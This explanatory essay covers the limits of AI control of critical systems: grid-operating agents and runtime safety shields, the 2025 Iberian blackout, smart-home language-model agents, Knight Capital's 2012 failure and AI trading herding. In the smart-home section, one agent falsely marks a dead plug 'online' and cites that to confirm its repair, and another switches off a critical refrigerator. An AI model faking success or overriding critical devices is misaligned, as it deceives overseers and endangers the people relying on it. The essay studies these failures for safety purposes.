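A demand forecast only informs the people who schedule power stations, but researchers also train AI agents to act on the grid directly by switching lines and changing what generators produce. They train these agents in simulators, where the agents can cause repeated blackouts without harming anyone. Good results in a simulator cover only the failures it includes, so an agent's safety in service depends on which failures the simulator's designers left out.

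### Keeping every line within its limit

Control-room staff have to keep the flow on every transmission line below the line's limit. Under the N−1 rule, a grid with N components must also stay within its limits after suddenly losing any one of them. Staff check this by simulating the loss of each line, transformer and generator in turn.

Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect a group of wind farms to a city. At a total of 240 MW, each line carries 80 MW and none is overloaded. But if one line tripped, the other two would have to carry 120 MW each, so the N−1 rule caps the total at 200 MW. If a line trips at 200 MW, the remaining two are exactly at their limits, and staff have to cut the total to 100 MW so that one line could carry it all if another tripped. The rule protects against two losses only if staff have time to make that cut before the second.

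Staff can relieve an overloaded line by redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. They can also change the grid's topology, the pattern of its connections, by opening a line or splitting a substation in two. Power divides among all the paths open to it, so a new pattern moves flow from one line to another. Changing the topology costs almost nothing, but the number of choices grows quickly. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 405 possible actions on a test grid with only 14 substations, or 203 without duplicates. Choosing three of those 203 actions in a row gives more than 8 million possible sequences.

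### The competitions

In Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions held annually from 2019 to 2023, entrants' software agents operated power grids in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. At each step, usually five minutes of simulated time, an agent could switch a line, rearrange a substation, adjust generators if that year's rules allowed it, or do nothing. Agents scored higher the longer they kept the grid running.

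Later rounds brought the game closer to the problem of unanticipated failure. In the 2020 robustness track, an adversary disconnected lines while the agent was playing. In the 2021 trust track, the agent also had to warn a human operator before it failed. This is hard because the agent has to recognise a situation it can't handle early enough for the operator to handle it, without warning so often that the warnings are no help.

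The winning methods changed almost every year. According to Zetto and colleagues, the 2019 winner introduced the rule that the agent does nothing until a line gets close to its limit, and every later solution kept it. Early entrants also tested their few most promising actions in the simulator before choosing one. Evolutionary search did best in one 2020 round, a tree search modelled on the chess and Go program AlphaZero won in 2022, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) combined with hand-written rules won in 2023. Expert systems with no learning took several top-three places.

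Zetto and colleagues retraced this progress on the 14-substation grid of the first competition. Each run could last up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Share of the 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning (DQN) | 89 | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 847 | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, redispatch only | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, topology only | 3,250 | 40.3% |
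| Same, trained in stages from easy to hard | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| Tuned reinforcement learning with added rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| Same search, simpler reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

The agent in the first row blacked out the grid about ten times faster than taking no action would have, which shows that a learned controller can do more harm than leaving the grid alone.

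The search begins when a line passes 98% of its limit. The agent tries an action in the simulator, runs the simulation forward until a line is again close to its limit, and tries another action from there. After up to 250 simulations, it has a tree of possible futures and picks the first action of the branch that keeps the grid running longest. The best version's only reward was one point for each step the grid kept running. A version whose reward also counted costs, spare capacity and the distance from the original topology reached only 4,484 steps.

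Learning contributed surprisingly little, as the search survived 7,220 steps without learned guidance and 7,250 with a learned policy. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the system's intelligence may come more from the search and the physical rules than from the learned policy. If they are right, the quality of the simulator matters even more, because the search relies on it entirely to predict the consequences of actions.

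The 98.4% is an average of the best results reached during training, so it slightly overstates the agent's performance. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of runs ended in a blackout. That is one blackout every two and a half years, which no grid company would accept from a controller working alone.

### A shield between the agent and the grid

Runtime shielding puts a separate check between the agent's decision and the grid. It combines a runtime monitor with a fallback. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, builds one for Grid2Op, which works as follows:

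1. The agent reads the state of the grid and proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates that action one step ahead and computes the loading of every line, meaning its flow as a share of its limit.
3. If no line would exceed 98%, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the shield substitutes another action.

In symbols, with $s_t$ for the state of the grid, $a_t$ for the proposed action, f for the simulator and $\rho_\ell$ for the loading of line ℓ, the action has to satisfy

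$$\max_\ell\, \rho_\ell\big(f(s_t, a_t)\big) \le 0.98$$

For instance, if an agent proposes to open one of the three lines to the city while they carry 240 MW, the simulation predicts a loading of 1.2 on the other two, and the shield blocks the action.

In the main text, Malik describes a shield that replaces the agent's proposed action by looking for the safe action closest to it, but in the appendix the replacement is to do nothing. The difference matters after a line has tripped, because doing nothing may leave another line overloaded until it trips too. The appendix also limits the agent to doing nothing or disconnecting one line, which leaves few ways to relieve an overload.

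Malik tested the shield on the 14-substation grid by forcing a line out of service, and ran each agent for 20 episodes of at most 200 steps.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single-level, with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the single-level agent's survival. But the lines still peaked at 114% of their limits on average, because a veto can stop an agent from making things worse but doesn't undo an outage that has already overloaded a line. These figures are inconsistent with Malik's description of safety as a "runtime invariant", a condition that holds at every step whatever the agent proposes.

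The two-level agent, in which a learned policy picks from a small set of abstract topology changes, did best. The shield vetoed only one of its actions in every four episodes, so the agent's success probably came mostly from how it chose its actions. Malik reports no stress test of a two-level agent without a shield, which would have shown whether this was the case.

A second experiment used a larger grid that the agents had not trained on. The single-level agent without a shield also survived all 200 steps (less than 17 hours of grid time), with a peak loading of 0.88 compared with 0.87 for the full system, so the test was too easy to show any benefit from the full system. The paper also describes the larger grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 nodes in another, but 59 lines could not connect that many nodes. The text still contains a drafting note about missing figures. Other researchers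 should repeat these experiments before anyone relies on them.

### Failures outside the shield's simulator

Malik's shield checked actions on the same simulator that stood in for the real grid, an advantage no control room has. Malik acknowledges that a real deployment would need a fast and reliable approximation of the grid. The shield could then approve an action that is safe in the approximation but unsafe on the real grid.

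Suppose the three lines to the city are carrying a total of 180 MW and an agent proposes to open one of them. The simulator predicts 90 MW on each of the other two, so the shield allows the action. But a technician has mistakenly set the relay on one of them to trip at 85 MW. It trips, and the last line has to carry all 180 MW. The simulator computed the flows correctly but didn't predict the trip, because it had no information about the relay.

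A shield can catch a hazard only if its simulator represents the hazard, its test includes the quantity that goes wrong, and the harm appears within the simulated period. A one-step look-ahead can miss an overload that builds up over several steps, as Malik also notes. Such a shield also checks only the agent's own proposed actions, so it cannot prevent a solar farm from disconnecting itself.

### The Iberian blackout

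The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a good test of this argument. People and conventional automation were running the grid, and nobody has linked the failure to an AI controller.

After the blackout of 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel's two leaders came from companies the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind, a cascade in which rising voltage disconnected generators. Previous defences had focused on power shortages.

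Equipment works properly only within a range of voltages, and relays disconnect a generator when its voltage gets too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Too much reactive power raises the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while heavily loaded lines, suitably controlled generators and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it.

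Between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid had two periods of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth between regions. Spanish and French staff damped the swings by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, explains that the trouble started here because these measures also raised the voltage. The swings had briefly lowered the voltage, so staff had disconnected some shunt reactors and had not yet reconnected them.

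Spain's solar and wind plants made the voltage rise worse. Most ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power each one absorbed rose and fell with the power it produced. A solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. When these plants cut their output at 12:32, they absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb more. The times and quantities below come from Power Magazine and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

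| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
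| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Each disconnection removed more absorption, so the voltage rose further and the next plants disconnected. Spain had little margin to begin with, because its rules allowed up to 435 kV on the 400 kV network but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some generators disconnected earlier than the rules permitted because their relays had the wrong settings. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, and grid operators could not see or control most of them.

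At 12:32, staff had connected only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity. They had to switch the rest by hand, which takes minutes because staff must first assess the situation and decide what to do. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, 21 seconds after the transformer tripped near Granada.

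### Why the automatic defences did not help

Both countries had plans to disconnect customers automatically when the frequency falls. This is normally a good defence because the remaining generators can then meet the reduced demand, which stops the fall. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* describes the frequency falling from the normal 50 Hz to 48 Hz as the plans took effect. The panel found that the plans had worked as designed.

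The defence systems were designed to respond to falling frequency, but the original problem was high voltage. By the time the frequency fell, so many generators had disconnected that Spain and Portugal were already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so the defences may have made the original problem worse. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel came to a similar conclusion.

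The panel found that more reserve for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It also tested the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia, which is the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that heavy rotating generators provide. In its simulations, more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

The blackout was at least partly foreseeable. The panel found that its causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, and it amended two recommendations from that investigation. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E panel had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage. Engineers knew about high voltage, manually operated reactors and badly set relays as separate problems, but nobody had prepared for all three in the same minute.

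### Restoring the power

Most large power stations need electricity to start, so restoring a dead grid is slow. Staff can import power from a neighbouring grid and extend it line by line, or use black-start units, generators that can start without an outside supply. Each black-start unit feeds a small island of customers, and staff then have to synchronise the islands and join them.

Spain used both methods, with help from France and Morocco. Several electrical islands failed, including those in Galicia, Toledo and Andalusia, and staff had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas. Power Magazine reports that some black-start units were hard to start, solar and wind plants that nobody could control upset the balance of small islands, and voice communications failed at distribution companies and power stations. The transmission operators' phones kept working. Portugal had its grid back at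 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00, almost 15 and a half hours after the collapse.

The panel's voluntary recommendations include realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. They also include reconnecting distributed solar in a controlled way, because an isolated section of the grid can collapse when too much solar returns at once.

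### Could a simulator have shown it?

A steady-state simulator such as Grid2Op computes the flows and voltages at which a grid settles after each change. With the right data, it could have represented part of the Iberian cascade. The simulated voltage would rise as solar farms absorbed less reactive power. If engineers added a rule that disconnects any generator above its voltage limit, and solved the equations again after each disconnection, the simulator would produce a chain of disconnections much like the real one.

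The steady-state simulator could not represent the oscillations, the staff's attempt to switch reactors in time to limit the rising voltage, or the loss of synchronism, because these happen between one settled state and the next. In the end there was no settled state to compute. Engineers use dynamic simulators for such events, which follow the grid through fractions of a second and need much more computation and data.

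Malik's shield would have missed even the part of the event that a steady-state simulator can represent, because it tests for overloaded lines. Light loading was one of the reasons the voltage rose, yet the shield would have rated the grid as safer as loading fell. It would probably have approved the measures that damped the oscillations and raised the voltage. The agents of Zetto and colleagues have the same weakness to some degree. They learned fastest and most consistently when they observed only line loadings, and adding the full measurements, including voltage, did not improve their survival. Observing only line loadings was a sensible design because agents lose the game through overloads.

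A more detailed simulator would help only to the extent that its data are accurate. In the Iberian blackout, some relays tripped earlier than their official settings specified, so a simulator using those settings would have given the wrong result. Small wind and solar plants totalling 208 MW dropped out in the final minute, and even after the investigation, nobody knows why some of them did. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the investigating panel had great difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. An AI agent would need the same data before a blackout happened.

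The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* calls on operators to model voltages and contingencies properly and to check that their defence plans are adequate. The ENTSO-E panel's most useful recommendations depend less on prediction. The panel wants generators to regulate voltage themselves and shunt reactors to switch automatically. These controls react to measured voltage, so they can work even when nobody has foreseen why it is rising. For the same reason, an AI agent on a real grid should have at least one check that uses measurements and does not go through the agent's simulator.

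### Language-model agents in a home without power

After the blackout, millions of homes also had to restart their own equipment. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated home during a complete outage. The models controlled simulated devices through Home Assistant, a widely used home-automation program, by repeatedly reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result.

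Each agent's job had three phases. Before the outage, it could charge an electric car to use as a battery, with four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. During the outage, it had to keep critical devices such as medical equipment running while saving 30% of the car's charge for an evacuation. When power returned, it had to restore every device to its previous state, starting with the critical ones. In every run, at least one device came back switched off, reset or unreachable.

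Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested nine models, seven of which have publicly available weights and so could in principle run locally when the internet is down. They tested each model with 15 random starting conditions, three warning times and two prompts, for a total of 810 runs. They wrote the first prompt themselves and produced the second with GEPA, a program that automatically rewrites prompts to improve scores, using 38 other synthetic homes. The table shows results for six of the models, with the original prompt first and the rewritten prompt second.

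| Model | Faults fixed | Critical demand met | Car battery left |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96% → 94% | 93% → 77% | 15% → 20% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94% → 94% | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81% → 89% | 96% → 85% | 16% → 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% → 29% | 95% → 87% | 7% → 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% → 4% | 92% → 94% | 7% → 7% |
| gpt-5-nano | 20% → 13% | 93% → 89% | 6% → 8% |

The best models repaired nearly every fault, which conventional home automation would struggle to do without a rule for each one, but results varied widely between models. The rewritten prompt often saved more charge in the car at the expense of power to critical devices. When the outage came without warning, qwen3.8-27b met 75% of critical demand with the original prompt and 47% with the rewritten one. With an hour's warning or less, no model kept the 30% evacuation reserve on average under either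 prompt.

The researchers sorted the failures into six types. Some agents described the right action but didn't take it. Others trusted their own earlier notes without checking the device history, applied a rule from one phase in another, or could not find and use the right tool. GPT-5-nano drifted out of its role and responded to a disaster alert by drafting a software bug report.

The sixth type, unsafe action, is the most serious for monitoring. Gpt-5-mini could not reconnect a television plug, so it published a message marking the plug as "online" and then used that message to confirm its repair. The home's status page would have shown a successful recovery while the plug was still dead, which is silent degradation produced by the agent itself. A shield that read the same page would also have received the false status. In another run, gpt-oss-20b switched off a refrigerator labeled critical.

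The title's comparison with grid operators is exaggerated. All the tests used one home with simulated devices, and the agents never had to satisfy anything like the N−1 rule. The study also does not cover many homes recovering together. If agents in 100,000 homes each switched on a 7 kW car charger as soon as power returned, demand would jump by 700 MW, about as much as the generation lost near Badajoz. A small electrical island could not supply that during restoration. A real deployment would need a random delay or a signal from the grid company, even though waiting would lower each agent's score.

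### What grid operators let AI do

Grid operators publicly describe much more modest roles for AI than running the grid. ERCOT presents machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives staff information and recommendations during critical moments. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, describes its trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and expects that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

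France's RTE has gone further with language models, but only for grid studies. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) connect agents to RTE's internal simulator. A user might ask what happens if a certain line fails. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, the user approves the plan, and other agents load the network, run the N−1 analysis and summarise any grid limits the failure would break. In preliminary tests, an agent completed such analyses on standard test grids and on grids of the size RTE operates. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often its results are correct.

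They want explicit human approval for critical actions, a record of every step, and limits on the tools each user can reach. For example, grid operators should not be able to change the grid's structure in the model. They say agents should assist experts, not replace them, and that the problems to solve before operational use include running long studies reliably, recovering from errors and producing traceable summaries.

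Human approval suits these studies, because each takes hours and a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. Approval would have been too slow to help in the 21 seconds after the transformer tripped near Granada. It also gives less protection than it seems to when the reviewer relies on the agent's simulator. RTE's software can export a study as a script, which an expert can rerun to check the agent's work. Rerunning it will expose a misread result or an invented number, but if the simulator has the wrong relay settings, the expert will get the same wrong answer as the agent.

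## Knight Capital's automated trading failure of 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital traded billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer wanted, and the firm took about 45 minutes to stop it. The software was a rule-based order router with no learned model. The case matters because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published an unusually detailed account of how Knight's staff noticed the failure and tried to fix it. That account, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), gives few clock times. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

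### Old code on one server

Knight's router, called SMARS, handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. It took a customer's order, known as a parent order, and split it into smaller child orders for different exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders of 100 and then stop.

Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that told the router which code to run. Knight's engineers reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router's code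 and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

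The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades per second. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It was also short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million. According to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and its rival Getco helped bail it out before the two firms combined.

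Each mistake was harmless by itself. Power Peg did nothing as long as no order carried its flag, and reusing the flag would have been safe if all eight servers had received the new code. A hazard list that considered each mistake separately would have missed the failure.

### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system responded to some customers' orders for pre-market trading by sending automated emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened.

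Nobody acted on the error emails about Power Peg because Knight had not designed messages of this type as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That conclusion relies on some hindsight, since someone would still have had to work out what the messages meant. But Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so even one email about it was unusual. A monitor that raised an alarm for any error message that had not appeared in the past month might have caught the problem, even though nobody had predicted the fault.

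Once trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and its data lagged when trading was heavy.

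Knight's staff knew early on that something was wrong, but they left the router connected to the market while they looked for the cause. This cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted about 1% of US share trading, which other brokers could probably have handled. However, Knight had no procedure for such incidents and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

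### A rollback that spread the fault

In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Rolling back to an earlier version of the software is a natural first response when a failure follows an update. But the older version also contained Power Peg, and customers were still sending flagged orders, so more orders triggered it. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share of flagged orders going wrong would have risen from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not give the time of the rollback, so its share of the loss is unknown.

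A rollback is safe only if the earlier version is known to be safe under current conditions. Knight's old code had run without trouble on 31 July because no order carried the flag that day. When Knight restored that code on 1 August, orders carrying the flag were still arriving. A rollback can also fail after an update converts customer records to a new format, because the previous version may be unable to read them.

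Knight could have tried the rollback on one server first. Watching that server's orders for one minute would probably have shown that the change made things worse. Knight could also have rejected flagged orders before they reached the router, or disconnected the router. Disconnecting it is crude, but a disconnected router cannot send orders, and staff can confirm that it is disconnected without understanding the fault.

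### Limits that work without a diagnosis

Some controls can limit a loss even when nobody knows its cause, because they check only orders, positions or prices. The table shows what several of them might have done for Knight.

| Control | What it does | Effect on Knight's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fill check | Compares shares traded with shares the customer ordered | Blocks the first excess order |
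| Exposure limit | Blocks new orders when the firm's total position is too large | Stops the router within seconds or minutes |
| Price limit on orders | Rejects orders too far from the market price | Little, because most of the damage could happen near the market price |
| Kill switch | Cancels a system's outstanding orders and blocks new ones | Stops the router once somebody uses it |
| Price bands | Prevent trades in one stock outside a moving range | Slow trading in the worst-affected stocks |
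| Market-wide halt | Stops all trading after a large fall in an index | Probably none |

Knight had a price limit on orders, set at 9.5% from the best price available when the router received the order. The limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. It would also have let through any number of unwanted orders at ordinary prices. A market-wide halt triggered by a fall in an index would probably not have helped, because Knight was buying and selling in nearly equal amounts and the effects of its trades on the index would largely have cancelled out.

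An exposure limit would have been more effective. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion if purchases and short sales are added together, and they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. The final loss was about 7% of that total. If the firm sets a limit M, the position grows at rate r, and τ is the delay between reaching the limit and stopping, then with a loss rate c,

$$\text{loss} \approx c\,(M + r\tau)$$

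Suppose the limit M is $50 million and the software checks it before sending each order, counting outstanding orders as if they had already traded. The delay is then zero, and the router stops after about 20 seconds with a loss of about $3.5 million. If the software counts only completed trades, and trade reports arrive ten seconds late, the position reaches $75 million and the loss is about $5.3 million. If a person takes ten minutes to notice the breach and stop the router, the position reaches $1.55 billion and the loss is about $109 million.

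These figures are rough. The router may have started slowly, and a smaller position would move prices less, so 7% is probably too high for the first two cases. But the calculation does not depend on what went wrong inside the router.

The limit must apply to the gross position, which is purchases plus short sales. Knight's net position, purchases minus short sales, was only about $350 million, or 5% of the gross figure. A limit on the net position would have triggered much later, if at all.

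Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million on the account where the positions appeared. At the average rate of accumulation, the router would have exceeded that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

### What a stop costs

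A kill switch stops new trades but does not undo earlier ones. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held positions worth $6.65 billion and had to get rid of them. A general rise or fall in the market would have done limited damage, because Knight held both long and short positions, and gains on one would have offset losses on the other. The greater danger was that Knight's own trading had distorted prices, so selling stocks it had pushed up by buying might push them down again. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

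Stopping trading can create a new risk. Suppose a firm buys $20 million of shares and is about to sell $20 million of index futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. If a kill switch blocks the second trade, the firm remains exposed to that fall. One solution is to keep allowing orders that reduce the firm's positions, but this requires accurate records of those positions, and Knight's monitoring tool produced inaccurate reports during the failure.

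Stopping a firm's trading can also hurt other traders, because markets depend on liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. Other firms can usually take the place of one that stops, but if a falling market triggers many firms' limits at once, buyers disappear, the price falls further and more firms reach their limits. The generators in the Iberian blackout disconnected in a similar cascade.

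Tight limits also cause false stops. Suppose a firm's gross position peaks at $30 million on an average day, with a standard deviation of $5 million. If the daily peaks are normally distributed, a $40 million limit would stop trading by mistake about six times a year, compared with about once in 125 years for a $50 million limit. At the 7% loss rate, the higher limit adds only $0.7 million to the cost of a real failure, so it is the better choice. Extreme days are more common in real markets than under a normal distribution, and false stops would tend to fall on those days, when customers most need to trade.

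### US and EU rules

The SEC adopted the main American rule for brokers, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight failed. As the SEC described it in 2013, the rule requires a broker with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block duplicate orders, orders with erroneous prices or sizes, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must also review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

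Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In the review, it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

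Since 2013, US exchanges have kept trading in each stock within a moving price band, which for most large companies is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close can halt the whole market for 15 minutes, as can a 13% fall, and a 20% fall closes it for the day.

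The EU's MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more explicit about kill switches. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, on any or all exchanges. It must also limit the price, value and volume of its orders before they leave the firm. Exchanges must be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price movement. Each exchange sets its own thresholds for this, whereas the American thresholds apply across the market. These rules limit the harm that trading can do, while operational-resilience law concerns how long a financial service can be unavailable.

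### When many models make the same trade

Exposure limits and kill switches also work on learned models, because they don't depend on how the software chose its orders. But a learned model can do harm without sending duplicate orders or breaching a limit. It may sell a reasonable quantity at a reasonable price for a bad reason, and models at other firms may do the same. If 100 firms each have a $50 million limit and each sells $40 million of shares in the same minute, the market has to absorb $4 billion of sales even though no firm has exceeded its limit.

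The danger depends on how closely the models' trades are correlated. Suppose n traders each place an order of typical size σ, either to buy or to sell, and the correlation between any two orders is ρ. The typical size of the total imbalance is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

When there are many traders, even a weak correlation between their orders makes the imbalance between purchases and sales much larger. With 100 traders each placing a $1 million order, the imbalance is typically $10 million if the orders are independent, because most purchases and sales cancel. It rises to $33 million with a correlation of 0.1 and to $71 million with a correlation of 0.5.

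Central bankers have become more worried about AI in trading. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though he named herding as a possible future risk (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, is concerned about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data.

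In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, adds that the effect could be worse if agents' objectives drift from those their owners gave them. She wants authorities to ask whether they can observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

Several experiments support the concern. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced conventional trading algorithms in a simulated market with language models of different abilities. The most advanced models tended to make the same non-corrective trades, which did not help bring prices back into line, and this correlation grew with capability. A firm that upgrades to a better model might therefore improve its own results while making the market less stable.

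*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares two kinds of AI investor that must decide whether to keep their shares in a simulated fund or redeem them for cash. One kind used Q-learning, which estimates the payoff of each action by trial and error. These investors all redeemed even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the hot stove effect, in which an investor that loses money by staying in the fund early in training may stop trying that option and so never learn that it is normally profitable.

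The other kind of investor, which used language models, never redeemed when the fund was sound. At intermediate levels of soundness, these investors failed to coordinate and were hard to predict. The result suggests that the type of model matters at least as much as whether AI is used.

### Reasons for caution about the evidence

Language models may also be less inclined than people to follow a crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. Each participant had private information and could follow it or go along with the others. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which participants ignore what they know and copy those before them,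 appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

This is good evidence against assuming that AI traders will copy each other more than people do. It does not rule out correlated trading, because models can reach the same decision without copying. If 100 agents use the same model and read the same headline, they may all sell before seeing each other's trades. An experiment that gives participants different private information provides little evidence about that situation.

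How an AI agent trades can also depend on the other agents in the market. *Machine Spirits* (2026) argues that earlier, reassuring results may reflect too little variety among the agents tested. In its simulated markets, advanced models that had traded on an asset's underlying value began to follow price trends when other agents in the market did. An agent that seems cautious when a firm tests it alone could therefore still join a rush of buying or selling in the real market.

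These are all simulations, and few financial firms currently give agents the freedom the simulations assume. Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents to a survey of UK financial firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Even including planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed results come from 105 full responses and do not describe the whole sector. A few large trading firms that use agents could also affect a market more than many small firms that use none.

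Machine learning models are more common than autonomous agents. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. Many of these algorithms do a narrow job, such as choosing when to send part of an order, so the estimate does not mean that AI decides what most investors buy.

### Stopping a market full of agents

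Regulators are still working out which safeguards would help. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of a "wait-and-see" approach, pointing to its simulations and scenario analysis. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to study which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also raises the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives, and of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse.

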